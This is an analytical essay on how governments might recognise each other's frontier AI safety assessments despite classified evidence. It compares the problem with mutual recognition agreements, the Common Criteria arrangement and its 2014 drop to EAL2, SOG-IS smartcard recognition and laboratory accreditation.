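# National security secrecy and the recognition of foreign frontier AI safety assessments

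## What it takes to accept another country's safety assessment

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. Before such a model is released, its developer, and sometimes also a government body, makes a safety assessment, which is a judgement on whether the model's risks are acceptable. They base it on tests of what the model can do and of its safeguards, the measures that stop users from getting harmful help from it. A handful of companies, most of them American, build the leading models, but people use them almost everywhere. Most governments therefore encounter a frontier model after someone abroad has assessed it, and have to decide how much to rely on that assessment.

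A safety assessment consists of a verdict, such as that a model is "below the threshold" for helping with biological weapons, and an evidence file, which contains the test tasks, methods, transcripts and scores behind the verdict. A government that wants to rely on a foreign verdict (the recognising state) would normally look in the evidence file for reasons to trust the government whose body did the assessment (the assessing state). But the evidence file for a frontier model is often secret, because the most important tests are dangerous-capability evaluations. These measure whether a model can help someone cause severe harm through a cyberattack or a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, and governments kept secrets about those subjects long before language models existed.

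### How a country accepts a foreign product test

A company makes a wireless router in country B and wants to sell it in country A. If the two countries have no arrangement, a laboratory in A may have to test the router even though a laboratory in B has just done so. Under a mutual recognition agreement, a laboratory in B tests the router against A's requirements, and A admits it without a second test. Checking a product, process or organisation against stated requirements is called conformity assessment. In *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation*, a study for the OECD, Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans (2016) counted more than 130 mutual recognition agreements, with telecoms equipment among the most common subjects. They stress that country A concedes little, since it keeps its safety objectives and procedures and accepts only that certain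 laboratories abroad are competent to apply them.

Country A relies on five things here. First, both sides read the requirement, such as a ceiling on radio emissions, in the same way. Second, there is a known method of measurement that gives two laboratories about the same number for the same router. Third, the tester is competent and stays competent. The phrase for this in the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, as reproduced in ILAC's *The World Trade Organization’s Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, is "adequate and enduring technical competence". It is usually shown by accreditation, an independent body's formal finding that a laboratory can do certain tests properly. Fourth, A's officials get a report they can read, with the product, the version, the method, the result and the margin of error. Fifth, A can check the results and withdraw its acceptance.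 An official can buy the router in a shop and measure it, or audit the laboratory, and A can remove the laboratory from its list if the results do not hold up.

Country A can more easily trust the laboratory's results without seeing all of its notes because it can always buy a router and measure it. An unreleased frontier model is not on sale, so a government that doubts a verdict on one cannot check it this way.

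Recognition usually concerns tests and certificates, whereas harmonisation and equivalence concern the rules. Harmonisation makes the rules the same in both countries. Equivalence leaves them different, and each country accepts the other's as good enough for the purpose. TACD's *Briefing Paper on Mutual Recognition Agreements* (2001), from a forum of American and European consumer groups, says recognition can build on harmonised rules, equivalent rules, or the importing country's own standards. The domestic regulator can still make the final decision. MBIE's *Mutual recognition*, a guide from New Zealand's business ministry, describes the regulator granting or refusing approval under its own law.

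Countries have a mixed record of accepting each other's safety assessments even for ordinary goods. In the 1990s, the United States and the European Union negotiated a mutual recognition agreement covering six sectors, with top-level political backing. Correia de Brito and colleagues found that by 2016 only two of the six worked, and these covered a fifth of the trade that the negotiators had expected. The parts on medicines, medical devices and electrical goods did not function, and the one on pleasure boats had lapsed ten years earlier. State secrecy is unlikely to explain these failures, so if countries do not recognise each other's AI assessments, that alone would not show that secrecy is the cause. Secrecy does play a role in the certification of secure computer products, where states recognise one another's certificates only up to a limited level of scrutiny.

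### The parts of a frontier safety assessment

To test whether an AI model would help an untrained person make a biological weapon, a tester starts from a threat model, which describes who the attacker is, which steps lead to the harm, and where the AI model could make a difference. Developers and state testing institutes write threat models, and security agencies may contribute what they know about real attackers. The more detailed a threat model is, the more it reveals, and a complete one is uncomfortably close to a plan for an attack.

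Test tasks turn the threat model into something the tester can measure, such as questions about why a laboratory protocol failed, or a trial in which only some volunteers have the model's help. Whoever wrote the tasks usually keeps them private, partly because their content can be dangerous. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, written by the Canadian AI Safety Institute in July 2026, notes that a useful test may need detailed questions and answers on making weapons or attacking computers. Publishing tasks can also contaminate the test, because the tasks enter the training data of later models and the test then measures memory instead of ability. Contamination affects harmless tasks too, and the paper concludes that only withholding a large share of a test set reduces it substantially. Some of the evidence file would therefore stay private even if no state classified anything.

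Elicitation is the prompting, tools and extra training that testers use to bring out the most a model can do. A reader who cannot see how it was done cannot tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or inadequate elicitation. The testers have this information, and often the developer does too, because they need its help for the deeper methods. The information is sensitive because anyone who wants the dangerous ability could use the same methods to get it.

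The tester and the developer hold the scores and the transcripts behind them. An overall score reveals little, but task-by-task scores show which steps of an attack the model handles well. In ISED's example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% confidence interval from 74% to 89%, so a rival that answers 87 correctly may be no better. A recognising state that receives the score without the interval may therefore read too much into it.

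Safeguard tests check whether the version of a model that the public will use refuses dangerous requests, and whether a determined user can get round the refusal with a jailbreak. A record of a successful jailbreak shows how to repeat it, so the tester and developer who share that record have good reason to keep it from everyone else until the developer has fixed the weakness.

The capability threshold is the stated level of dangerous capability at which extra duties or precautions begin. It is the least secret part, because developers publish their thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a research organisation that itself tests models, found them in nine of twelve company policies. The thresholds differ, so a model could cross one company's threshold without crossing another's. In the versions METR compared, Anthropic asked whether a model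 could significantly help people with a basic technical background to obtain and deploy a weapon. OpenAI asked whether it gave novices meaningful help beyond the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind asked about additional expected harm "at severe scale", against a baseline without generative AI.

Lawmakers have not set a shared risk threshold either. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI define their own risk tiers, subject to conditions such as measurability, and California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds. Both countries could point to the same emission limit for the router, but no shared requirement exists for frontier AI, and secrecy is not the reason.

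A known method for these assessments only partly exists. When NIST, the American standards institute, released draft guidance for comment in early 2026, it wrote that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". The draft covered automated benchmarks, the simplest kind of test, but not trials on human volunteers or attempts to break safeguards.

The last part is the verdict, which the developer or the testing institute issues and usually publishes. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, sorts the contents of a biological assessment by how widely they should be shared. The table shows this scheme alongside the usual holders of each part.

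| Part | Usual holder | Widest audience in the Forum's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Developer, testing institute, security agencies | Trusted networks; mostly private for the gravest threats |
| Test tasks | Whoever wrote them | Public for harmless examples; private for closed datasets |
| Elicitation | Tester, often with the developer | Trusted networks; general principles and hours spent may be public |
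| Scores | Tester and developer | Public for headline figures; trusted networks for the detail |
| Safeguard tests | Tester and developer | Private while a specific weakness stays open |
| Threshold | Developer, in a published policy | Not in the scheme |
| Verdict | Developer or testing institute | Public, as an overall level of risk |

Experts consulted by the Frontier Model Forum disagreed about whether elicitation should be public, though many wanted it to be. Some also argued that a claim that a model cannot do something calls for more openness than other claims, because outsiders need to be able to look for what the testers missed. That seems right, since the value of a bare "below the threshold" result depends on how likely the tests were to catch a dangerous model. But if a model has crossed the threshold, the Forum expects researchers to withhold most of the harmful detail.

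The middle tier matters most for recognition between countries, but it is vaguely defined. The Forum includes "relevant government agencies" in its trusted networks without specifying which governments. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) argued that it was in the British and American testing institutes' own interest to share some categories of information with their foreign counterparts, deliberately withhold others, and decide on the rest case by case. In February 2026 the British institute, AISI, still listed what evaluators should and should not share among the open questions that the institutes had discussed with industry. The Canadian paper of July partly answered this question by permitting jailbreak results to be sent securely to government institutes in the international network, but it does not require any institute to send anything.

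### UK AISI, CAISI and the EU AI Office

Three public bodies recur in this subject, and they are less alike than their work suggests.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a technical body within the British government. Its paper *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the institute's task as giving governments an empirical understanding of how safe frontier systems are. UK AISI cannot legally compel a company to share a model and depends on developers' goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). It gets access to models before release through voluntary agreements. In the autumn of 2026, this access turned out to depend on the American government as well, which first told OpenAI and Anthropic to hold their models back and then relented, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing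 Trump Policy*.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) by October 2026. It began in 2023 as an AI safety institute without regulatory powers, and companies at first cooperated with it voluntarily, but it is now part of the administration's framework for testing models before release. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) put its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and reported that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

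The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is a regulator. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, distinguish it from the British, American and Japanese institutes for that reason, although the Office also evaluates models and represents the EU among those institutes. Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model, request access to the model to evaluate it, and fine a provider that refuses.

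This mismatch is an obstacle in its own right. Country A can rely on country B's laboratory tests of a router because A's law gives the resulting certificate legal effect. A favourable finding by UK AISI has no legal effect in Britain, and in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) the institute disclaims any wish to mandate requirements for developers. The AI Office could read such a finding with interest, but before accepting it, the Office would have to decide what legal weight to give a document that has none in Britain.

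### Three sources of secrecy

Classification is the most formal source of secrecy. A state classifies information by how much its disclosure would damage national security; the American levels are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. A reader needs both a clearance for the relevant level and a need-to-know, meaning that their duties require that particular information. A cleared official in a ministry that regulates AI may well have no need-to-know for a file on nuclear weapons. Release restrictions also limit access by nationality. The American marking NOFORN bars all foreign nationals from seeing a document, while other markings list the countries whose officials may see it.

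Under originator control, the body that produced a piece of information decides on each onward transfer, even when a partner already holds a copy lawfully. Suppose CAISI gives UK AISI classified results on a model, UK AISI bases its verdict partly on them, and the European Commission then asks for the grounds. UK AISI cannot pass on the American results without American consent, and if it has incorporated them into its own analysis, it may have to withhold much of that too. The Commission may then have no way to learn what CAISI found, even if it trusts UK AISI and UK AISI trusts CAISI.

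In an August 2026 commentary, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, accepted that the White House had reason to classify details that could help a cyberattacker. But it also said that outsiders who see only the decision can attribute an approval to cronyism or to evaluators who ignored problems, and can be just as suspicious of a refusal. If Americans view their own government's decisions this way, a foreign ministry has no reason to trust those decisions more.

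Security bodies can also close a test to outsiders without classifying anything. When an intelligence or cyber-defence agency runs the testing or supervises the testers, it tends to talk to other security agencies, its usual partners. The American centre has moved in this direction. It wrote its October 2026 guidance on AI testing incidents with a centre of the National Security Agency, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. In the same month, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cited an unnamed official as saying that three of the centre's senior staff would answer to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. Critics told the Associated Press that findings could be altered or muted in deference to the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the centre more money and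 influence, which is also possible. Security clearances would not remove a recognising state's doubts about this arrangement, since even a complete evidence file would not show which results an official had decided not to pursue.

Rivalry is the remaining source of secrecy. Developers don't want competitors to learn before release what a model can do or how they built it to do so, and the Frontier Model Forum names proprietary concerns alongside misuse as a reason to keep training data and purpose-built benchmarks private. States have a similar motive. Other governments can learn from a detailed score on offensive cyber tasks what the model's home country might do with it, or from a poor score that the country is behind. Much of this reluctance should end when the model goes on sale, because anyone can then run their own tests. It persists for versions without safeguards, which show a model's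 full capability and which outsiders seldom get.

In practice, the three reasons for secrecy overlap. A single file on a cyber test might contain classified attack techniques, come from a laboratory under an intelligence agency, and include results that would embarrass or flatter a company that is raising money. Even if the techniques were declassified, the other two reasons could still keep parts of the file secret.

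### Arrangements in force

As of December 2026, there is no publicly known binding arrangement for recognising frontier safety assessments. Existing cooperation is limited to work on methods and some sharing of information.

The widest forum is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which began in 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In July 2026 it completed its first guidance document, written for third-party evaluators (NAAIMES, 2026). AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) presents the guidance as a way to make evaluations more comparable, with advice on benchmark choice, settings, scoring, elicitation and log-keeping. The guidance supplies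 part of the known method that a recognition agreement would need, but it does not oblige any member to accept another's result.

Bilateral agreements go a little further in covering sensitive material. In the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), announced on 13 October, the two governments promise regular exchanges on capabilities, risks and evaluation methods. They will use Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting. The Five Eyes is the intelligence partnership of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, and six of the network's ten members, including the European Union, do not belong to it. The announcement uses the word "recognition", but it refers to AI security practices under future interoperable standards. The two governments go no further on joint testing than "exploring" coordinated evaluations.

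Britain and Canada are among the countries best placed to accept each other's safety assessments. They have exchanged secrets for generations, and neither has much reason to fear the other's AI industry. Secrecy between them can explain only part of their caution, though American control over American information may explain some of the rest. They also lack a common threshold and a mature assessment method, and Britain, at least, issues no verdict with legal force that the other could recognise.

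## The Common Criteria arrangement and its limit on assurance levels

In 2000 a group of governments, several of them acting through their signals-intelligence agencies, agreed to accept each other's security certificates for computer products. Most of the evidence behind each certificate stays private because it includes the maker's design documents and sometimes its source code. This makes the arrangement the nearest working precedent for recognising a foreign safety assessment of a frontier model. In 2014, however, the members lowered the maximum depth of testing for which they accept each other's results.

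### What the laboratory examines

The Common Criteria are an international standard, ISO/IEC 15408, for evaluating the security of products such as operating systems, firewalls and the chips in passports. They brought together national schemes that the United States, Canada and various European countries had set up in the 1980s and 1990s, according to *Changes in store for Common Criteria* (2010), a trade-press article in Route Fifty. An introductory brochure dates version 2.0 to May 1998, after two years of review and trials. The standard is meant to make the results of independent evaluations comparable, according to the ISO/IEC draft text.

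An evaluation starts from the security target, a document in which the maker describes the product, the threats it should withstand and its security functions. The laboratory tests those claims. Buyers or a technical community write a similar document, called a protection profile, for a whole class of products, such as firewalls. Any maker can then claim that its product meets the profile. Without a shared profile, two firewalls may have passed quite different tests because their makers claimed different things.

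The evaluation also has an assurance level, from EAL1 to EAL7. A higher level means only that the laboratory looked at the product's security functions more closely, not that the product has more or better ones.

| Level | What the laboratory sees | Attacker it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| EAL2 | Descriptions of the interfaces, an outline of the design, user guidance, the maker's own test records | Basic |
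| EAL4 | The design in detail, down to single modules, and source code for the security functions | Somewhat stronger ("enhanced-basic") |
| EAL5 to EAL7 | Increasingly formal descriptions of the design, with mathematical ones at EAL7 | Moderate at EAL5, high at EAL6 and EAL7 |

An attacker's strength depends on things like time, expertise and equipment. A maker can also add single requirements from a higher level, which the certificate shows with a plus sign. *Comparing certificates*, from sec-certs, a project that collects certification documents, contrasts two such certificates. The first, for a Hitachi product at EAL2+, has no requirement on source code and reaches level 2 of 5 (AVA_VAN.2) for vulnerability analysis, in which the laboratory tries to break the product. The second, for a product of the German company cryptovision at EAL4+, includes one and reaches level 5 (AVA_VAN.5).

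NATO guidance contrasts this approach with most other security testing, in which testers look for faults from the outside. A Common Criteria evaluator first learns how the product works internally, and so needs the maker's secrets. A foreign government that wanted to repeat the work would need them too.

### One product from the laboratory to a foreign buyer

Panda Security, a company in Bilbao, makes a program that records how other applications behave and classifies them. According to certification documents collected by sec-certs, Panda itself sponsored the program's evaluation, and Applus Laboratories carried it out at EAL2 plus flaw remediation, which covers the maker's procedures for handling security flaws found later. Panda claimed no protection profile, so its own security target alone determined what Applus had to check. In March 2018 Applus passed the program on every requirement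 and therefore on the whole evaluation.

When a product passes evaluation, the laboratory sends a detailed evaluation technical report to a certification body, in this case the Centro Criptológico Nacional, which belongs to Spain's intelligence service. The certification body reviews the laboratory's work before issuing the certificate and publishing a certification report. The *Arrangement on the Recognition of Common Criteria Certificates* (2000), the founding text of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA), defines this report in its glossary as a public document that summarises the results. By that definition, the report also confirms that the laboratory applied the criteria and methods correctly and that its conclusions are consistent with the evidence. The United States divides the work in the same way. Approved laboratories evaluate products, and a validation body under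 the National Security Agency (NSA) checks the results and deals with other countries about recognition.

Suppose a German ministry wants to buy Panda's program. It can read the certificate, the security target and the certification report. *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, published by Germany's information security agency, BSI, includes Spain among the countries whose certificates the agency accepts, up to EAL2 with flaw remediation, so the ministry needs no second evaluation. The technical report corresponds to the evidence file of an AI assessment and the certificate to its verdict, but the certification report has no settled counterpart in AI. In that report, a government body that has seen the evidence publicly vouches for the laboratory's handling of it.

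### The terms of the arrangement

Bodies representing thirteen countries took part at the start, including the NSA and its British, Canadian and Australian counterparts, but also Finland's finance ministry. The CCRA distinguishes participants that authorise certificates from those that only consume them, which need no evaluation capability of their own. Common Criteria's *News and Events* (2025), the notice page of the arrangement's website, lists 36 participants after Cyprus joined in August 2025. There were 18 authorising schemes in March 2023, so roughly half the members rely on assessments they could not have issued themselves.

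Britain moved from the first group to the second in 2019. Its National Cyber Security Centre said that evaluating individual products was becoming less relevant, that British buyers and developers showed limited demand for it, and that a national scheme was no longer an appropriate use of its resources. Britain had the expertise to continue, but chose to depend on certificates from abroad, which it still recognised.

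The members check each other's certification bodies. A new body needs the unanimous consent of the existing participants, who first carry out a shadow certification, in which their experts follow the applicant through real cases. They then plan to reassess each body at least every five years. Laboratories need a licence from their certification body, as well as accreditation or an equivalent legal basis. A recognising state therefore forms its opinion of a foreign body every few years and accepts its certificates without reviewing the file on each product.

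A participant can still decline a certificate if recognising it would conflict with national, international or European law, and in particular if it is considering the product for protecting classified information. The refusal then holds "in respect of that application only", so a defence ministry can refuse a foreign certificate for its classified network while a tax office in the same country accepts it. If participants cannot settle a dispute about a certificate, any of them may stop recognising it after informing the management committee. The arrangement is not legally binding, and recognising a certificate is not a guarantee of the product.

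The text therefore covers state secrecy only narrowly. The members excluded classified uses from the arrangement and left sensitive government systems to separate agreements. The rule on commercial secrecy is broader, and allows a laboratory, certification body or participant to disclose a company's protected information only with the company's written consent. Otherwise, participants should try to share whatever is relevant to the arrangement, as far as their national laws allow.

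### Why the ceiling fell from EAL4 to EAL2

Under the arrangement of 2000, participants recognised certificates up to EAL4. They ratified a new version on 8 September 2014. BSI explains that participants have since recognised certificates whose evaluations strictly followed a collaborative protection profile, and other certificates only up to EAL2, together with flaw remediation. The old rules still applied to certifications already under way, and to the maintenance of old certificates, until September 2017. Under the new ceiling, other participants still recognise an EAL4 certificate, but treat it as though the evaluation had stopped at EAL2.

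International technical communities write the collaborative profiles. These groups often include governments, vendors, laboratories and academics, according to a brochure by NIAP (2023), the NSA's certification programme. Supporting documents list the checks a laboratory should make on the type of product each profile covers. Much of what an EAL4 evaluator would have had to judge for herself is therefore published before the evaluation begins.

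Two years before the change, the members explained their motives in CCRA's *Vision Statement*. They wanted to raise the general security of ordinary commercial products without severely affecting their price or delaying their availability, which they said required more standardisation and comparable, reproducible results. The management committee's note on its Paris meeting (CCRA, 2012) records that all nations agreed on the collaborative profiles and expected them to help achieve "repeatable, comparable, effective evaluation results". Two unnamed nations objected to the limit of EAL2 for everything else.

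The United States had already introduced its own restrictions in early 2010, when NIAP announced that it would accept products for evaluation only if they claimed to meet an American protection profile. If no such profile existed, NIAP might still consider the product, but only at EAL2. Route Fifty called this policy a step back from mutual recognition, and the 2014 arrangement looks much like an international version of it.

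Complaints about time and cost were old by then. FCW's *GAO* (2006) reported that evaluations commonly took 10 to 18 months, though the head of one testing laboratory said that two to four weeks was possible. A Gartner analyst told the magazine that certification was often too slow for defence and intelligence agencies. Critics cited by Route Fifty pointed out that the evaluation cycle did not fit a product life of 18 months, so the maker might have stopped selling the product by the time a buyer had the certificate.

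Doubts about the laboratories' evaluations help explain why the members stopped trusting EAL4 certificates that had already been paid for, which cost alone would not explain. Gerald Krummeck, who headed a German laboratory, wrote in atsec's *Programming the Evaluation Robot* (2012) that the management committee had failed to establish a common and sufficiently high standard. Some nations had apparently concluded that they could no longer trust other nations' certificates up to the old level. Krummeck was inferring this from outside the committee, and his firm sold the kind of expert evaluation that the reform was about to make less valuable. But companies that bought evaluations saw a similar problem. Intel (2011) called for more consistent evaluations to increase trust in certified products, and it wanted recognition across the participating schemes to grow.

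State secrecy may also help to explain why recognition stopped at EAL4 in 2000, but it does much less to explain the drop to EAL2 in 2014. A government may not want others to learn how its own experts attack well-protected products. FCW reported that only government laboratories in the United States could test at EAL5 to EAL7, which may reflect that concern. EAL2 lies below the level at which a laboratory sees source code, but the lower ceiling does not keep code out of laboratories, because a maker that wants an EAL4 certificate still has to show it. Before 2014, participants could already refuse certificates for classified uses, and companies could already refuse to let their secrets go abroad.

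Governments seldom announce that they distrust an ally's laboratory or are keeping an attack technique secret, so the official reasons may be incomplete. But the committee's statements, the American policy of 2010 and the complaints from industry give a consistent account that doesn't depend on state secrets. The old system's main problems seem to have been laboratories of uneven quality and results that nobody could compare, while cost and delay made it harder to defend.

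Confidentiality probably made the unevenness worse. If one country's laboratories were lax, the others could not easily discover it from a public certification report, and they fully examined the certification body only every few years. The members chose to specify the tests so tightly that less depended on the evaluator's judgement. Krummeck thought this would fail because products of the same type still differ too much for a checklist. He wanted competent evaluators to write down what they did and why instead, as judges do, so that another expert could follow the argument and challenge it. His approach requires somebody outside the laboratory to read the reasoning, so secrecy hinders it far more than it hinders the use of a public checklist.

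The lower ceiling also changed who pays for deeper evaluations. As atsec (2012) pointed out, when an evaluation falls outside the arrangement, the customer who demands it must pay the whole cost, even for an ordinary commercial product. A government can still have a product without a suitable profile evaluated at EAL4, but it can no longer count on other governments to accept the result and so share the cost.

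### Higher recognition among fewer countries

European governments had their own agreement before the wider arrangement existed, and it recognized certificates at higher assurance levels. It is called SOG-IS, after the committee of senior officials behind it. BSI's *European recognition of Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC)/Common Criteria (CC) certificates* describes three versions. The first, in 1998, covered certificates under an older European standard. The second, in 1999, extended recognition to Common Criteria certificates, up to EAL7 for those from Germany, France and Britain, and later the Netherlands. Like the wider arrangement, the 1999 version left participants free to decline a certificate for products that would protect classified information.

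The third version, SOG-IS's *Mutual Recognition Agreement of Information Technology Security Evaluation Certificates* (2010), is more restrictive. It sets a general ceiling of EAL4 and allows higher recognition only in agreed technical domains. The first domain was smartcards and similar devices, where recognition reaches EAL7. Only the German, French, British and Dutch certification bodies qualified for it at the start, and Spain's followed in 2013. So the Europeans also gave up general recognition at the top of the scale, four years before the wider arrangement lowered its own ceiling. They kept it for a type of product for which their experts had together worked out methods of attack and a way to rate them. Secrecy seems unlikely to explain that pattern, since the attacks on smartcards are among the more sensitive things these laboratories know.

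To qualify for a domain, a body must provide additional proof of competence and use the common documents on attack methods. The agreement also excludes purely commercial certification bodies, on the ground that recognition requires trust between governmental organisations as well as compliance with standards. Two or more qualified participants carry out periodic assessments, and they should give priority to bodies suspected of no longer complying.

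For smartcards, a working group of certification bodies, laboratories and developers, known as JHAS, maintains a points scale for rating attacks and a catalogue of attack methods. The scale is public, and conference slides by Slegers show how it works. The laboratory scores an attack once for the effort of working it out and again for the effort of repeating it on another card. If working it out takes an expert, for example, that adds 5 points, and more than six months of work adds at least another 5. An attack that scores 31 points or more is beyond the strongest attacker the evaluation considers. The catalogue is restricted to people who need it for their work, because a good description of how to extract a key from a chip would also help a thief.

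Here, states recognise each other's most demanding certificates even though the central part of the method, a catalogue of attacks, is secret. This works because the assessors share the catalogue with each other. The Spanish certification body, for example, can use it to judge whether its French counterpart tried the right attacks. A country that accepts certificates but does not issue them does not need the catalogue, because it relies on several competent bodies having it and checking one another.

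The governments also share a strong need for high-assurance evaluations. European rules require at least EAL4 with AVA_VAN.5 for the software in identity document chips, according to *The new paradigm of security certification* (2020) by Eurosmart, the industry association for such products. Border officers have to rely on the chips in foreign passports, so a sloppy evaluation in one country would harm every government in the circle.

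The European Union has since turned this agreement between agencies into law. The Commission adopted a common certification scheme, the EUCC, in January 2024, and it has applied since February 2025. An EUCC certificate is valid throughout the Union, so member states no longer decide individually whether to recognise it. The scheme keeps the special treatment of technical domains. It did not settle recognition beyond the Union. In comments on the draft, Eurosmart (2023) called this a significant uncertainty and asked member states to uphold the rules of the wider arrangement until the EUCC had an equivalent agreement with other countries. It also complained that the draft made no provision for protection profiles recognised outside the EU. Closer integration within the smaller group can evidently make relations with the wider arrangement harder, and here again state secrets are not the cause.

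### The Franco-German agreement on fixed-time certificates

Full evaluations remained slow and expensive, so France and Germany each created a lighter certificate, the French CSPN and the German BSZ, with a fixed amount of working time for each evaluation. In March 2022 the two national agencies agreed to recognise the certificates as comparable, in ANSSI's *Mutual Recognition Agreement of Cybersecurity Evaluation Certificates* (2022).

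The laboratory normally gets 25 person-days, which the agencies can adjust, usually to between 15 and 50. It gets 10 more if the product relies on cryptography for essential security functions. The laboratory checks whether the security functions exist and work as the maker describes, reviews the user guidance, analyses the cryptography, and spends much of its effort trying to break in. It needs the skill to imitate an attacker at AVA_VAN.3, the level of a normal EAL4 evaluation. It does not get the full design file, and it sees source code mainly for the cryptographic analysis. The maker may not change the product during the evaluation, even to fix a bug.

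The two countries thus accept from each other demanding penetration tests, done by skilled people using their own judgement, with little of the paperwork of a normal evaluation. They agreed to this before they had any system of peer review between them, and the agreement provides only that they will consider one after two years. Instead, the agencies hold technical meetings twice a year to discuss difficulties in evaluations and work on common methods. The two countries even accepted certificates from the previous 36 months that did not fully meet the new requirements. Long cooperation under SOG-IS presumably made this easier.

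Either agency may refuse to recognize a certificate if evidence shows that the process fell short of the requirements, if recognition would break the law, or if one of them requires its own national method for the product. The third ground is significant because it allows for disagreement about how to test a product even between agencies on excellent terms. The agencies limited the agreement to two countries and two years, intending to make it permanent if it proved useful.

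### What carries over to frontier models

Some parts of the Common Criteria arrangement would suit AI assessments with few changes. Governments could check each other's testing institutes every few years instead of asking for every evidence file. They could publish something like a certification report, in which a body that has seen the evidence confirms that the tests were sound. A country without a testing institute could join and rely on other members' verdicts. A government could also accept a foreign verdict for the general market but refuse it for its own classified systems, so that the most sensitive cases would not block all the others.

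The smartcard catalogue is the most encouraging part of the precedent, since the assessors share dangerous knowledge and the recognising states do well without it. But the holders of that knowledge want it to circulate among competent testers. A chip maker sells in all these countries and gains if every laboratory tries the same attacks. An agency with classified knowledge of nuclear or biological weapons has no comparable interest in telling foreign testers what to look for, and originator control may prevent an institute from passing the knowledge on even if it wants to. The catalogue may be a good model for jailbreaks, where developers and testers both want to find the weaknesses, but it is a poor model for test tasks that draw on weapons secrets.

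The larger difference is that nobody can write a security target for the dangerous abilities of a frontier model. A certified product has such a document, and most of the evaluation consists of comparing the product with it. A model's developer did not design its dangerous abilities one by one and, like everyone else, finds out about them by testing. A laboratory can finish checking a firewall against a list of functions, but tests of a model have no such end point, since a low score may only reflect inadequate elicitation.

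Vulnerability analysis is the one part of the Common Criteria that shares this difficulty with frontier AI testing, because in both the tester is looking for something that may not exist. General recognition no longer covers the levels at which that search is most demanding. Recognition at those levels survived for smartcards, where assessors shared a catalogue of attacks and a scale for rating their difficulty. France and Germany later agreed to a moderate version of recognition, based on evaluations lasting a fixed number of days. Frontier AI has no agreed scale for rating attack difficulty yet. A government could at least ask how many days the testers spent and what skills and tools they had, and treat "below the threshold" as a finding limited to that amount of effort.

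A Common Criteria certificate also applies to one version of a product, and mutually recognised certificates stay on the arrangement's list for five years, as Common Criteria announced in 2017. Developers of frontier models, by contrast, release new ones within months and change the safeguards, tools and instructions around a model while it is in use. If an evaluation took as long as those of 2006, the developer would often have replaced the model before it was finished.

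## Accredited laboratories and state institutes as assessors

In the Common Criteria arrangement, a government agency vouches for the testing laboratory to foreign buyers. For most other products, accreditation bodies, many of them private, do this, and the laboratory may never deal with a foreign government. State institutes and a few private organisations test frontier AI models, but there is no established system of either kind for showing other countries that they do it well.

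### How a laboratory earns trust abroad

The laboratory that tests routers in country B must first meet ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories. It requires trained staff, calibrated equipment, methods that the laboratory has shown to work, and an estimate of the uncertainty in its results. The records must be detailed enough for someone else to reconstruct the test. The laboratory must also keep commercial and other pressure from affecting what it reports.

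A national accreditation body then checks the laboratory. Britain has UKAS, and the United States has several, including ANAB. These bodies follow their own standard, ISO/IEC 17011, which among other things bars them from selling the kind of testing they assess. Their assessors read the laboratory's procedures, watch its staff at work and return at regular intervals. Accreditation covers only specific tests, so being accredited to test radio emissions is not evidence that a laboratory can test batteries.

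Country A may know as little about B's accreditation body as about the laboratory, so accreditation bodies evaluate one another. Evaluators from other countries watch the body's assessors work, often in real laboratories. Regional associations organise much of this evaluation. According to *International recognition*, a page from IAAC, the association for the Americas, a regional association itself needs global recognition to take part in the international system.

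Until the end of 2025, the resulting arrangements were managed worldwide by ILAC, mainly for laboratories, and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), mainly for bodies that certify companies and products. UKAS describes the principle behind these arrangements as "accredited once, accepted everywhere". According to ANAB's *Global Accreditation Cooperation*, a single successor to both organisations, the Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, began operating on 1 January 2026. Its one mutual recognition arrangement covers what the two older ones did (IAF, 2026), and existing accreditations remain valid.

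That slogan is a little overstated, because the arrangement's members are accreditation bodies, which cannot bind governments. Acceptance still depends on A's own law or on an agreement with B.

### The agreement of 1998 and its failures

The European Community and United States' *Agreement on Mutual Recognition* (1998) covered six sectors and mostly failed. Under its terms, each side names designating authorities, which choose and supervise the laboratories and other assessment bodies on their own territory. When one side proposes a laboratory, the other has 60 days to confirm or oppose it, and must support any objection with documented evidence that the laboratory lacks competence or breaks the rules. Once the laboratory is listed, the importing side must accept its results.

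The importing side can also challenge a listed laboratory in writing, with reasons, and the laboratory can reply. If two committees each fail to settle the matter within ten days, the challenger can have the laboratory suspended. The importing side normally continues to accept results from before the suspension. The two sides can inspect a laboratory together if both agree. Regulators may still withdraw an unsafe product from the market, but must give the other side their reasons within fifteen days.

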